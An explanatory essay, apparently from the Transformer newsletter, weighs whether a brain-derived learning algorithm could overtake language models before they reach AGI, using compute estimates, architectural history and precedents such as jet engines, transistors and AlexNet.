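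Skilled programmers can partly make up for a poor fit between an algorithm and the chips it runs on. Byrnes guesses that this kind of optimisation might make a careless early version about 20 times faster, but the gains stop once the chip is fully used. The original FlashAttention, which reorganised one step of the transformer to move less data, made some training set-ups three times faster. A new algorithm would start without the years of optimisation that transformers have had, and without the changes that Byrnes presumes chip designers have made to suit transformers since 2019.

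### Byrnes's case for a short climb

Byrnes guesses that human-level AI will run at human speed on about one gaming processor, and that training it from scratch will need no more hardware than that. He thinks researchers would use about ten H100s, and expects training to take a couple of weeks on them. This roughly agrees with the 2 × 10^22 operations he allows for training, which ten H100s could finish in 23 days at full speed, or two months at a more realistic 40% of full speed. But the estimate depends on his opinions about what the brain computes, and he doesn't defend it in the post.

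He also expects little further research to be needed. Once the new kind of AI does something visibly impressive that language models can't, he thinks reaching superintelligence will take 0 to 30 person-years of work, spread over zero to two calendar years. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, the same progress takes millions of person-years.

Byrnes attributes the difference to language models reaching a useful level quickly by imitation, while a system that learns for itself has to work its way up to human understanding. Anything that would stop such a system from becoming superintelligent would probably have stopped it from becoming useful, so the hard problems will have been solved by the time people notice it. Developers can then give it more neurons, run it faster and make copies. If they get stuck, they can look for missing tricks in the neuroscience literature,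 which he estimates at 100,000 papers.

He bases this on AlphaZero. It took a lot of work to get a program to teach itself to play go as well as a skilled human, but very little more to get it far beyond that level.

Byrnes counts his two years from when the system is visibly relevant to AGI, not from when somebody writes down the algorithm. He says that reaching that point takes a lot of work, and he expects developers to make training fast and parallel before then, while the system is still obscure. His two-year estimate is therefore compatible with several earlier years of validation.

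### Greenblatt's reply

In the most detailed reply in the comments, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt says he expects early versions of the new algorithm to be inefficient, perhaps needing 1,000 times as much computation as a human lifetime to match top experts. They would first become useful on large clusters. He thinks somebody with far more computing power than a gaming processor would train a system that could automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on such a processor. He also doubts that an algorithm with a simple core would be quick to develop, because modern language models took many years to develop even though a 30-page guide could explain most of how one works.

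Greenblatt also reads the history of go differently. Programs using tree search were playing respectably by about 2009, but none beat a professional in an even match until AlphaGo did in 2015, and AlphaGo first beat a top professional in 2016. The field therefore took years to cross the human range, although AlphaGo Zero, the direct forerunner of AlphaZero, once designed, went from roughly the level of the world's 1,000th-best player to somewhat above the best in about 25 hours of training.

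The day is the right comparison for validating and scaling a brain-derived algorithm if it arrives complete, and the years are the right comparison if it arrives in pieces. AlphaGo Zero came late in the long development of go programs and built on existing work in tree search and deep neural networks. A brain-derived system would probably also have weak early versions, like the go programs of 2009, even if few people paid attention to them.

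Greenblatt also estimates how much more computation would be needed. Performance at go rose by perhaps two to four standard deviations of human players' skill for every tenfold increase in training computation. Going from two standard deviations above the median player to a strongly superhuman 7.5 would then take 30 to 300 times as much computation. For AI generally, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around the level of the best humans. If that rate applied to the whole distance, it would take about 38,000 times as much computation.

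Applying these factors to Byrnes's 2 × 10^22 operations shows how much depends on the starting point.

| Assumption | Operations to reach strongly superhuman level | Cost at $200,000 per 3 × 10^23 |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's estimate, improving as fast as go | 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^24 | $400,000 to $4 million |
| Byrnes's estimate, improving at 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold | 8 × 10^26 | About $500 million |
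| The same, but 1,000 times less efficient | 8 × 10^29 | About $500 billion |

In the first row, thousands of organisations could afford the climb. In the second, only large companies could, and they could do so soon. In the third, everybody would have to wait for better algorithms or cheaper chips. The table covers the climb beyond skilled human level, so AGI would need much less computation. Under the 1,000-fold assumption, reaching skilled human level would take 2 × 10^25 operations, about as many as training GPT-4 took.

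Byrnes later concluded from the history of language models that, apart from the transformer and the correction of 2022, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 had probably made training less than ten times more efficient. As a check he used nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. He suggests that this 600-fold saving is the product of factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better algorithms, 2.5 for optimisation and 8 for better data. He takes the modest share for algorithms as a sign that researchers get close to the best possible efficiency soon after adopting a method, so a new method would not need a long period of improvement. He says that he is not an expert on training language models and that the analogy is weak evidence.

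If the first working version were 1,000 times less efficient than it needed to be, and its developers improved its efficiency by 30% a year, the rate Byrnes estimates for language models, they would need 26 years to close the gap. The quick development Byrnes expects therefore requires the first version to be fairly efficient already, or one further idea to supply most of the missing efficiency.

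Another commenter argued that evolution builds in small steps, so the brain's algorithm probably combines many such ideas, perhaps 20, each useful when it appeared. Developers might find a few, get a mediocre AGI, and then spend years on the rest. Byrnes answered that a system with only a few would do nothing that language models can't. Someone else compared the problem to copying a steam engine part by part, where the machine may not run until the last part is in place. In that case, the years of work would come before any impressive results, but would still lengthen the time from discovery to AGI.

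### Whether existing data centres shorten the wait

Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that a new paradigm will scale much faster than the transformer did. The transformer's first commercial success, ChatGPT, came five years after the transformer was invented. He says that most of those years went to scaling up, and "we've already scaled up." In his view, any leading company willing to bet on a paradigm invented in 2030 could quickly train models the size of a human brain.

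Existing computing clusters could train a new algorithm at large scale within months. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year, or more than a thousandfold in five years. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed could now repeat GPT-4's training in six days. It could finish a run of 10^27 operations, the figure implied by Ajeya Cotra's more cautious assumptions about the brain, in nine and a half months.

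But Alexander doesn't show that scaling was most of the delay. His own list of landmarks includes training on human feedback, which arrived in 2022 and helped turn a text predictor into a usable chatbot. The corrected advice on model size came the same year. Some of that research needed large models to experiment on, so big data centres would have sped it up too, but researchers still had to run the experiments and understand the results. Existing machines could plausibly reduce five years to two or three, but researchers would still need time to work out what to try next.

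The companies that own the machines also have to agree to run the new algorithm. Alexander expects them not to risk a new paradigm while language models still improve with scale, but to try several within months if that improvement stops. Language models' progress therefore affects both rates in the catch-up formula. If they keep gaining 15 points a year, the new algorithm will have trouble getting chips and will probably improve slowly, but if they stall, chips become available and the score it has to match stops rising.

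### How long the whole process might take

Once somebody has written down a brain-derived algorithm that works, one to ten years to AGI seems a defensible range. One year would require a few months of successful trials and then the quick climb Byrnes expects. Ten years would include about five for developers to find the right settings, as they did with the transformer, and another five to make the system efficient and train it. Cheap medium-sized experiments and existing data centres make ten years less likely than it would have been in 2017. But one year would require the first version to be efficient, easy to tune and suited to current chips, so about four years is a reasonable middle estimate. Even if the algorithm were discovered tomorrow, language models would have until about the end of 2030 to reach AGI first.

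## Deciding whether language models would absorb a new idea or be replaced

Language models and a brain-derived algorithm may merge, although the four-year estimate treats them as separate competitors. Suppose neuroscientists work out how the brain stores the day's events, OpenAI builds the method into a successor to Astra, and the result meets every definition of AGI. Both the neuroscientists and advocates of language models would claim success. Anyone judging the head-start argument needs a rule for such cases, preferably chosen before one happens.

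### Four tests for who won

Four questions help to tell absorption, which keeps the pretrained core, from replacement, which makes it unnecessary.

- Does pretraining on human text still supply most of the ability?
- Do the old weights and data carry over?
- Do the same chips and teams serve?
- Does the old system remain useful alone?

"Most of the ability" is hard to measure. A pretrained model might solve 0.1% of some tasks, and 90% after reinforcement learning, while reinforcement learning without pretraining solves none. Removing the reinforcement learning would lower the score by 89.9 points and removing the pretraining would lower it by 90, so each seems to supply nearly all of the ability. A more useful question is whether developers could reach the same level without a pretrained model, given similar time and money. If they could, the new idea replaced language models; otherwise,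 language models absorbed it. This removal test should decide the matter, and the answers to the other questions help predict its result.

Reusing old training data is better evidence that language models have absorbed a new idea than reusing old weights, because developers sometimes train a new flagship model from scratch even when they have changed very little. Shared data isn't conclusive either, because a brain-like system with no pretrained language model inside it would be a replacement even if it read Wikipedia as a student does.

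Continued use of the same chips and teams is weak evidence that language models absorbed a new idea rather than being replaced. A brain-derived system would probably train in existing data centres with many of the same engineers, so the continuity would show which companies had succeeded without showing which way of learning had. Whether the old system is useful without the new idea is also only a rough guide. A pretrained model makes a poor product without further training, yet the chatbots built from it are still considered language models.

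### What developers have added so far

| Addition | What changed | What stayed | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-feedback training | Which answers the model prefers | The network and almost all its knowledge | Standard since 2022 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | How the model works through a problem | The network and most of its knowledge | Standard since 2025 |
| Mixture-of-experts layers | Which weights handle each token | Pretraining and attention | Common in large open models |
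| Hybrids with state-space layers | How most layers carry information between tokens | Pretraining and a few attention layers | Models of up to 550 billion weights |
| Diffusion | The order in which the model writes | Text data, chips and sometimes weights | Small commercial niche in 2025 |
| Built-in memory | Some weights change as the model reads | Pretraining and usually attention | Research models in 2025 |

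Human-feedback training is a clear example of an idea that language models absorbed. Transformer describes it as mostly teaching a model to express what it already knows in an agreeable way. When OpenAI applied it to GPT-3 in 2022, the whole procedure used less than 2% as much computation as pretraining.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers began almost as cheaply. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported spending $294,000 to turn its base model into the reasoning model R1, about a twentieth of the reported cost of training the base model. Willison (2025) quotes Andrej Karpathy calling this kind of training the "de facto new major stage" of 2025. It was also growing fast, and in July 2025 xAI's launch charts for Grok 4 showed about as much computation going into reinforcement learning as into pretraining.

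If that share kept rising, pretraining might become a convenient warm start that developers could skip. Language models would then have turned into something else without any single step that looked like a replacement. The removal test should therefore be applied to the system that reaches AGI, not to the models it developed from.

Mixture-of-experts layers change the network itself. An ordinary layer uses all its weights on every token, whereas a mixture-of-experts layer has many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes an Nvidia model that replaces the standard layers of an earlier model with layers of 128 experts. Each token uses six of these, plus two experts that all tokens share, so only 3.2 billion of the model's 31.6 billion weights are active at a time. The method dates from 2017, like the transformer,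 and Noam Shazeer worked on both. Models that use it need less computation to reach a given quality, and they still learn by predicting human text.

Diffusion looks more radical, because the model no longer writes one word after another. In training, developers hide a random share of the words in a passage, and the model predicts them from the rest. To write, it starts with a block of blanks and fills in many at once, over several passes. Google showed an experimental version, Gemini Diffusion, in May 2025, and the start-up Inception Labs sells a fast one called Mercury. But Dream 7B, a diffusion model from the same year, started from the weights of Qwen2.5, an ordinary language model, and Ant Group later converted ordinary models with up to 100 billion weights into diffusion models. So even next-word prediction isn't essential to language models, and pretraining on human text better describes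 their core.

A brain-derived idea would be most useful for memory. In Y Combinator's interview *Demis Hassabis*, the head of Google DeepMind likens current methods to "duct tape", because developers put everything in the context window, even what is wrong or unimportant. People can hold about seven digits in working memory and a model can hold a million tokens, but he points out that a million tokens is only about 20 minutes of live video. Titans, a design that Google researchers published around the start of 2025, adds a small network whose weights change as the model reads, and change more when the text is surprising. The largest version tested had 760 million weights, far fewer than frontier models have. Titans also learned from human text, so if something like it succeeds at scale, language models will have absorbed the new idea.

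### Hybrids and how little of the transformer has to stay

Hybrids are the hardest of these cases to classify because they remove most of the transformer's best-known part, attention, which compares each new token with every earlier one. A passage of n tokens needs about n²/2 comparisons in every attention layer, so a million tokens need about 500 billion, or more if the layer makes several kinds of comparison. The model also has to keep a record of all the earlier tokens. A state-space layer, such as Mamba-2, instead updates a fixed-size summary with each token. This takes much less computation and memory, but the summary can lose details.

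*NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes models made mostly of Mamba-2 and mixture-of-experts layers, with only a few attention layers to move information precisely between distant tokens. Nvidia scaled this design up to 550 billion weights, with 55 billion active for each token, in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), and was still releasing hybrids in October with *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the internal design of their flagship models, so outsiders don't know whether those models are hybrids too.

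A hybrid doesn't have to start from nothing. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) writes the output of each layer as

o = m × o_full + (1 − m) × o_linear

where m is 1 if the layer keeps full attention and 0 if it switches to linear attention, a cheaper relative that also uses a fixed-size summary. A developer with 32 layers who can afford full attention in eight of them has 10,518,300 ways to choose the eight, so deciding which layers to keep is a research problem in itself. Several groups have built hybrids by converting finished models, and *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists a number of their methods. An early one, from 2024, reused the weights of the attention layers it removed. With a quarter of those layers left, the model did about as well on tests of chat as the original.

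The remaining attention layers seem to do work that the others can't easily take over. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that the linear layers in hybrids determine what information the model needs and the attention layers retrieve it. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) similarly proves that even exponentially more linear layers make up for very little missing attention. The proof concerns particular mathematical tasks, so it doesn't show that every useful model needs attention. Under the removal test, hybrids are clearly a case of absorption, however much of the network has changed, because a hybrid without pretraining on human text would know nothing.

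### When the rule decides the answer

Loosely defined terms have already caused problems for forecasters. Two AI researchers, Sasha Rush and Jonathan Frankle, bet on whether a "Transformer-like" model would still lead most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. People can bet play money on the same question at Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, where the chance stood at 64% at one point. Commenters there asked whether hybrids and mixtures of experts counted, and Rush reportedly told one of them that a mixture is a transformer as long as each expert is. On another forecasting site, Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) showed a 98% chance, though only 19 people had taken part. The two groups may have disagreed about AI, or only about what "Transformer-like" means.

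Even a precise rule can leave it unclear whether a model is a transformer. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* (44% at one point) requires attention, including linear attention, to do most of the mixing of information between tokens. In Nemotron 3, Mamba-2 layers do much of that mixing. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy* lists Mamba among the linear-attention models, which would make Nemotron 3 a transformer. But most engineers call Mamba a state-space model, and by that classification Nemotron 3 probably isn't a transformer.

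The head-start argument is open to the same problem. A frontier language-model system, as defined at the start, includes the pretrained model and all its tools. Suppose somebody builds a brain-like AGI that learned everything from its own experience, and a company then lets its chatbot use it as a tool. On a literal reading of the definition, a language-model system has now reached AGI. The same would be true of any future invention once somebody connected it to a chatbot, so the head-start argument would be true by definition and would predict nothing. A rule that is too strict is equally unhelpful. If only pretrained transformers with no further training count, the leading systems had already stopped being language models by 2022.

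The removal test avoids both mistakes. If the brain-like system is still an AGI with the chatbot disconnected, it has replaced the language model. If neither system is an AGI alone, the language model has absorbed the new idea, but this outcome is worth recording separately from one in which language models needed no such help. In that case, the head-start argument's conclusion would hold only in a weaker form, and its premise about incremental gains would be wrong.

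Systems that add a new component to a language model should also be compared with a language model alone, because if both produce the same result, it isn't evidence that the component helped. Unreasonable Labs, a start-up, combines language models with explicit symbolic reasoning because its co-founder Yuan Cao thinks language models alone can't produce truly new ideas. The company says that its system, when asked for a strong, flexible and light 3D-printed sheet, proposed a lattice modelled on butterfly wings. The Transformer reporter and her editor gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8 and got a similar design, which looked passable to them, though neither is an engineer.

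### Why absorption may be likely

Hassabis's even odds in the Y Combinator interview were on whether one or two ideas, such as continual learning, long-term reasoning or better memory, must be added to existing techniques. Asked about large-scale pretraining, human-feedback training and step-by-step reasoning, he was "pretty sure" that all of these would be part of the final design, and couldn't imagine discovering in a couple of years that they were a dead end. He therefore gives replacement very little chance. He also told Big Technology that the known techniques still had plenty of room for progress.

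His company has invested heavily in pretrained models, but he also knows about the alternative, since he wrote his doctorate on the hippocampus. He recalls that DeepMind's 2013 Atari-playing program learned partly by replaying stored experiences, an idea borrowed from the way the brain replays events during sleep. The program was otherwise an artificial neural network with ordinary training, so it is a small precedent for adding a brain-derived idea to an existing system.

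Scott Alexander expects laboratories to reach for proposals they have "lying around" if scaling stalls. Some evidence suggests they have such proposals. Palazzolo, in *Why Some Researchers at OpenAI, Thinking Machines and Amazon Want to Change*, reports interest in changing the order of the training stages. Dubach, in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as betting on a new architecture that would improve on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs. Hassabis says that Google's world model, Genie, which represents a rival approach, sits on top of Gemini, the company's main language model.

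Alexander claims in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that a new paradigm will most likely start wherever language models stop and improve at the same rate. This is plausible for an idea that language models absorb, but an algorithm that begins with no knowledge can't start where they stop. His argument would also work if OpenAI threw away its language models and trained a brain-like system in the same buildings. Progress in AI would then continue on trend, as he predicts, but the head-start argument would have failed. He shows that today's leading companies are likely to stay ahead, but not that language models are.

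Whether language models would absorb a new idea from the brain or be replaced depends largely on what the idea is. In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Patel interviews Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist who suspects that AI researchers have neglected the goals that the brain trains itself on. Marblestone thinks evolution may have produced the equivalent of a lot of Python code that gives different brain areas different goals at different ages, rather than one simple goal such as next-token prediction. He also suggests that each area of cortex may learn to predict any part of its input from any other part.

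Patel asked why developers couldn't get the same effect by changing how they train existing networks, and Marblestone answered that this "may be the way." Diffusion language models already do a limited version of this because they learn to fill gaps anywhere in a passage, and developers have converted ordinary language models into them. If the brain's advantage comes from better training goals, language models could probably absorb them. But Marblestone also allows that the brain may not use backpropagation, and a different learning rule would be much harder to fit to existing weights.

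The record overstates the case for absorption. All six additions in the table kept pretraining on human text, but a list drawn up by looking at language models will include only ideas that suited them. An idea that needed a fresh start would have been a poor use of resources while language models were improving every few months, so it would now be in a small laboratory with no results to show.

### A learner with no use for the old core

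Steven Byrnes objects to the word "just" when people say that a new paradigm would be "just" another kind of machine learning. He expects it to differ fundamentally from language models because it won't learn by imitation. His example in *Foom & Doom 1* is that when Alice says something he doesn't understand, he notices his confusion and says "huh?", whereas a language model in pretraining learns to say what Alice said. Children who grow up without a grammatical language invent one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with their sign language, but a language model trained on text with no grammar would not.

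If Byrnes is right, a pretrained model gives the new learner very little to build on. Its weights encode what people tend to say, and the learner needs to work out for itself why they say it. One reader of his post objected that developers can mix human data with trial and error in almost any method. Byrnes replied that a module that made Alice repeat whatever Bob said would hinder her understanding. But he accepted that predicting what Bob would say helps her, and predicting what people would say is what language models do best. A brain-like system might therefore keep a language model to consult, as a person keeps an encyclopedia. By the removal test, this would still be replacement if an actual encyclopedia would have been enough.

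Commercial pressure would lead every laboratory to try adding a new learner to Astra early, because the learner would begin with Astra's knowledge and not have to learn most of it from scratch. But Byrnes expects the combination to perform no better than a language model. Researchers could test this as soon as they had the algorithm, by training one copy from random weights and another from a pretrained model, then comparing the two on problems neither had seen. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero is one case in his favor, since it became stronger than AlphaGo without the human games that AlphaGo had started from.

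It seems very likely, perhaps 85%, that language models would absorb a partial discovery, such as a better set of rewards or a better way of storing memories, because such a discovery does little by itself and language models are the obvious place to use it. The whole algorithm could by definition reach general intelligence without help, but developers in a hurry might reach it sooner with a combination that depended on a pretrained model. A chance of a quarter to a half seems reasonable for that, given how little anyone knows about whether the combination would work.

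### If a language model finds its successor

Language models might also discover the next paradigm themselves. Marblestone raised this possibility with Transformer but doubts it will happen soon, because he thinks going outside their own paradigm will be too hard for them. Byrnes expects them to help, but only in the way that PyTorch (the standard programming toolkit for neural networks) and Google search have. He adds that he isn't sure he even cares, because he is concerned with what happens after the discovery.

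The laboratories have published measures of how much research their models do. In a September 2026 post about the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to build a fully automated researcher by March 2028. But people still set the priorities at OpenAI, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention.

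An outside test was less encouraging. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are limited evidence, and Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since.

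Even taken at face value, Anthropic's 26% implies a modest gain in speed. If Claude did its share instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times faster (1/(1 − 0.26)). If the search for the brain's algorithm sped up by the same factor, and the earlier estimate of a 10% to 40% chance of discovery by the end of 2036 left out such help, the range would rise to about 13% to 50%. The real effect is probably smaller for now, because someone studying the cortex has to wait for microscopes and animals as well as for code. The effect could become much larger if Claude's share keeps growing.

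More importantly, the measures count work inside the current paradigm, where people have already decided what kind of system to build. Hassabis draws a similar distinction using go. AlphaGo found the famous move 37 in the second game of its 2016 match against a champion, but he would like a system that could invent go itself, given only a description of a game that takes minutes to learn and lifetimes to master. He thinks today's systems clearly can't, though a sufficiently creative person using them might. Finding a new paradigm is more like inventing go than finding a move in it. A better measure would count the methods that models proposed without being told where to look and that still worked in full-scale training.

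If a language model discovered the brain's algorithm, language models wouldn't necessarily have reached general intelligence first. The algorithm would be a separate system from the model that discovered it, just as language models are separate from the human brains that invented them. A model that could solve, unaided, a problem neuroscientists have failed to solve for decades might already be an AGI under the educated-adult definition, in which case language models would have come first. But it might instead be a brilliant specialist that still couldn't retain what it learned from one day to the next, and then the algorithm could reach general intelligence before it did.

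## Checking the argument against earlier technologies

Anyone can find a precedent for the answer they already prefer. Advocates of language models can cite silicon, which has outlasted every material engineers proposed to replace it with in computer processors, and critics can cite the jet engine. A fairer method is to choose a reference class first, meaning a group of comparable past cases, and then count how often each outcome occurred. The class has to depend on features people could see at the time. "Disruptive technologies" is not a usable class, because nobody knows that a technology belongs in it until it has won.

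A brain-derived algorithm would work on a different principle from language models and would almost certainly perform worse at first on the main measures. So the natural reference class is earlier technologies that worked on a new principle and entered their market behind the leader.

### How often newcomers pass the leader

*Demystifying Disruption* (Sood and Tellis, 2010) tracked all 36 technologies ever sold in seven markets, including electric lighting, computer memory and painkillers, for an average of 50 years. It counted technologies as separate only if they relied on different scientific principles, so LEDs and incandescent lamps count as two, while lamps with carbide and tungsten filaments count as one. In each market, it compared the best product of each technology on one main measure, such as resolution for monitors.

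In the study, 55% of the technologies passed the leader and 45% never did, but the 55% includes technologies that were already better when they went on sale. Of the 17 that entered behind, only six, or about one in three, later got ahead. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is wide, from about 14% to 62%.

Even one in three probably overstates a brain-derived algorithm's chance of overtaking language models. The sample leaves out ideas that never got beyond the laboratory, and nobody has discovered a brain-derived algorithm yet. The newcomers also had decades to catch up, whereas a brain-derived algorithm has to do it before language models reach AGI. However, technologies that appeared after 1960 overtook the leader more often than earlier ones, so the older half of the sample may make the rate too low for a modern industry.

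Established companies introduced slightly more than half of the technologies that started behind, and theirs were more likely to pass the leading technology than those from new firms. This fits Scott Alexander's expectation that today's leading AI companies will stay ahead, whether or not their language models do.

### Whether progress follows an S-curve

People often assume that a technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, and finally flattens out as it nears its limit. The usual formula for this S-curve is

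P(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where P is performance, L is the limit, k is the speed and m is the midpoint. If language models followed such a curve, one could in principle read off how much improvement they had left.

In practice, the limit is almost impossible to estimate from the early part of the curve. Well before the midpoint, P is approximately L × e^(k(t − m)), which grows exponentially. Doubling L and moving m later by one doubling time gives the same early curve, so a technology with twice the limit looks identical until growth begins to slow.

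Slowing progress isn't reliable evidence either, because Sood and Tellis found that most technologies don't follow an S-curve. They go years without improving and then improve in bursts. Gas-discharge lighting stagnated while arc-discharge lighting overtook it, then regained the lead after almost 20 years. In four cases in the sample, the lead changed more than once. Whether language models stagnate or improve quickly in a given year is therefore weak evidence of how close they are to their limit.

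### How often progress jumps

Steven Byrnes expects a brain-derived system to go very quickly from obscurity to superintelligence. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes how the research group AI Impacts looked for comparable jumps in 38 technological trends. The group extrapolated each trend and calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate each new advance represented. Ten events clearly represented more than a century. For example, the maximum explosive power per kilogram rose from about half that of TNT to twice that over roughly a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons then raised it to about 4,500 times that of TNT.

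About a third of the trends contained at least one such jump, but the group had chosen many of the trends because somebody suspected a jump. On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance of a jump in any year, or about 1% over a decade, so a jump soon is unlikely. But jumps supplied 14% of all the progress, which is too much to ignore when explaining where progress comes from.

The most relevant examples involve a technology that could not compete until it passed a threshold. Ocean liners held the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until 1919, when two British airmen flew across nonstop at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could already reach about 30 miles an hour in 1903, as fast as the record-holding liner averaged six years later, but no aeroplane could cross until its range reached about 1,600 miles. A brain-derived system might similarly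 do nothing useful until its last essential part was in place.

If so, some underlying measure ought to be improving quickly beforehand, as range and speed did for aeroplanes. Grace points out that anyone watching rockets in the 1950s could have predicted the jump that came with intercontinental missiles. Advocates of brain-derived AI have no comparable trend to show yet, and the progress of Monty, the program that recognises household objects, has been steady but too modest to count as one.

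### How incumbents respond

Adner and Snow (2010) write in *Old technology responses to new technology threats* that companies that stay with an old technology have two main options. They can race, by improving the old technology enough to hold off the new one, or retreat to customers for whom the old one is still the better choice. Klein (2009), in *Niche Markets for Obsolete Technologies*, gives two of Adner and Snow's examples of retreat: hospitals kept one-way pagers because the weak signals interfere less with medical equipment, and some listeners prefer vinyl records. Chandrasekaran, Tellis and James (2021) stress in *Ensuring Market Entry or Survival During Disruptive Technology Innovation* that old and new technologies can also share a market for a long time.

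Only the racing response matters for the head-start argument, because a technology that retreats would not reach AGI first. Some historians claim that old technologies improve unusually fast when a new one threatens them. They call this the sailing ship effect, after the idea that sailing ships improved more in the 50 years after steamships appeared than in the previous 300. *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) cites similar claims about iceboxes and steam locomotives, and about gas lighting, which improved so much that it nearly bankrupted Edison's young electric company.

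The effect is disputed even for sailing ships. Sandro Mendonça argued in 2013 that their main improvements came before steam was a serious competitor, so competition from steam can't have caused them. Rita McGrath explains that Daniel Snow, who studied carburettors, found two other reasons why an old technology's average performance may improve late in its life. It can borrow parts developed for the new technology, or it can lose the customers it served worst. Suppose carburettors give 30 miles per gallon in small cars and 15 in an equal number of large ones. If every large car switches to fuel injection, the average for carburettors rises from 22.5 to 30 although no carburettor has improved.

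*Threat Rigidity or Threat Action* also argues that threatened firms respond rationally and inventively, and rejects the older view that they cling rigidly to a doomed technology. But even if the sailing ship effect is real, it would probably add little to language models' progress. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already compete so hard with one another that they are unlikely to have large improvements they would pursue only if a brain-derived rival appeared.

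### Late starters that won

Jets replaced piston engines because propellers lose efficiency as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound and their tips go supersonic. Engineers predicted this limit from physics well before they reached it. In April 1939 a piston-engined Messerschmitt set a speed record of 469 miles an hour, which remained the official record for piston aircraft for 30 years. The first jet aircraft flew that August and was roughly 100 miles an hour slower, but a British jet reached 606 in 1945. Air forces adopted jets first because they would accept heavy fuel consumption in exchange for speed. Airlines took longer, and the Boeing 707 entered service only in 1958, 19 years after the first jet flight.

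Much of the old investment was still useful. Jets used existing knowledge of airframes, and the US Army chose General Electric to build its first jet engine because the company already made turbines for piston engines' superchargers.

Vacuum tubes had a less definite limit than propellers. They gave off heat and burned out, and the ENIAC computer of 1945, which had about 18,000 of them, lost one every day or two. Engineers could still extend the technology, and in the late 1950s IBM built air-defence computers with about 50,000 tubes each. Bell Labs had demonstrated the transistor in December 1947. It first sold in hearing aids, whose users would pay more for a small device with a longer battery life, and then in portable radios. In 1959 IBM delivered the 7090, a transistor version of its 709 tube computer. The 7090 was about six times as fast, and customers could keep using their 709 programs.

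Image recognition is a closer comparison because the winning method was loosely inspired by the brain. Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an early artificial neural network, in the late 1950s, but by 1971 most AI researchers preferred to write rules by hand, as Transformer recounts. Neural networks survived in niches such as reading handwritten cheques. In the ImageNet contest, programs had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a photograph belonged to. The best programs in 2010 and 2011 used features that researchers designed by hand, and the lowest error rate fell from 28.2% to 25.8%. In 2012 a deep neural network called AlexNet cut it to 15.3%, and within a few years nearly every leading entry was a deep network.

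At the earlier pace of 2.4 points a year, the fall from 25.8% to 15.3% would have taken more than four years, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of the trend. This agrees with AI Impacts' finding that AlexNet was not a large jump. The network reused the contest's labelled photographs and ran on two chips made for video games, but made the hand-designed features unnecessary. Both sides can cite this case, because an idea from the brain won, but more than 50 years after Rosenblatt's perceptron.

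Machine translation switched to neural networks faster. Phrase-based systems looked up fragments of a sentence in large tables of translated phrases and combined the results. In 2014 Google researchers trained a neural network to translate from English to French. It scored 34.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 33.3 for a phrase-based system and 37.0 for the best system at the time. When they used the network only to choose among the phrase-based system's suggestions, the score was 36.5. Two years later Google began replacing its phrase-based service with a neural one and reported about 60% fewer errors on simple sentences.

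Developers therefore first used the network as a component of the system it later replaced. Similarly, if developers first use a brain-derived method to improve language models, the method could still replace them later. Google had more invested in phrase-based translation than almost anyone, yet it switched quickly because the new system needed the same translated texts and ran in the same data centres.

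### Incumbents that outlasted the forecasts

Optical lithography is the most thoroughly studied case of an incumbent that refused to die on schedule. Lithography machines print circuits on silicon by projecting light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating called a resist. The smallest feature they can print is

R = k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and k depends on the mask, the resist and the factory's skill. In the late 1970s experts took k to be 1, NA to be at most 0.167 and the shortest practical wavelength to be 0.24 micrometres. That gives a limit of about 1.4 micrometres, and they expected X-rays or electron beams, which have much shorter wavelengths, to take over within about a decade.

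Henderson shows that this "physical" limit depended on what customers wanted. Chipmakers insisted that the image stay sharp over a depth three times the size of the smallest feature, R. The depth of focus is 0.5 × λ / NA², so with k at 1 its ratio to R is 0.5 / NA, and a ratio of 3 requires an NA of 0.167. As factories learned to position wafers more precisely, they could accept a ratio of about 1, which allowed an NA of 0.5. Lens makers learned to build such lenses, and better resists brought k down to about 0.5 in research settings. The limit fell to 0.5 × 0.24 / 0.5 = 0.24 micrometres, a sixth of the original forecast.

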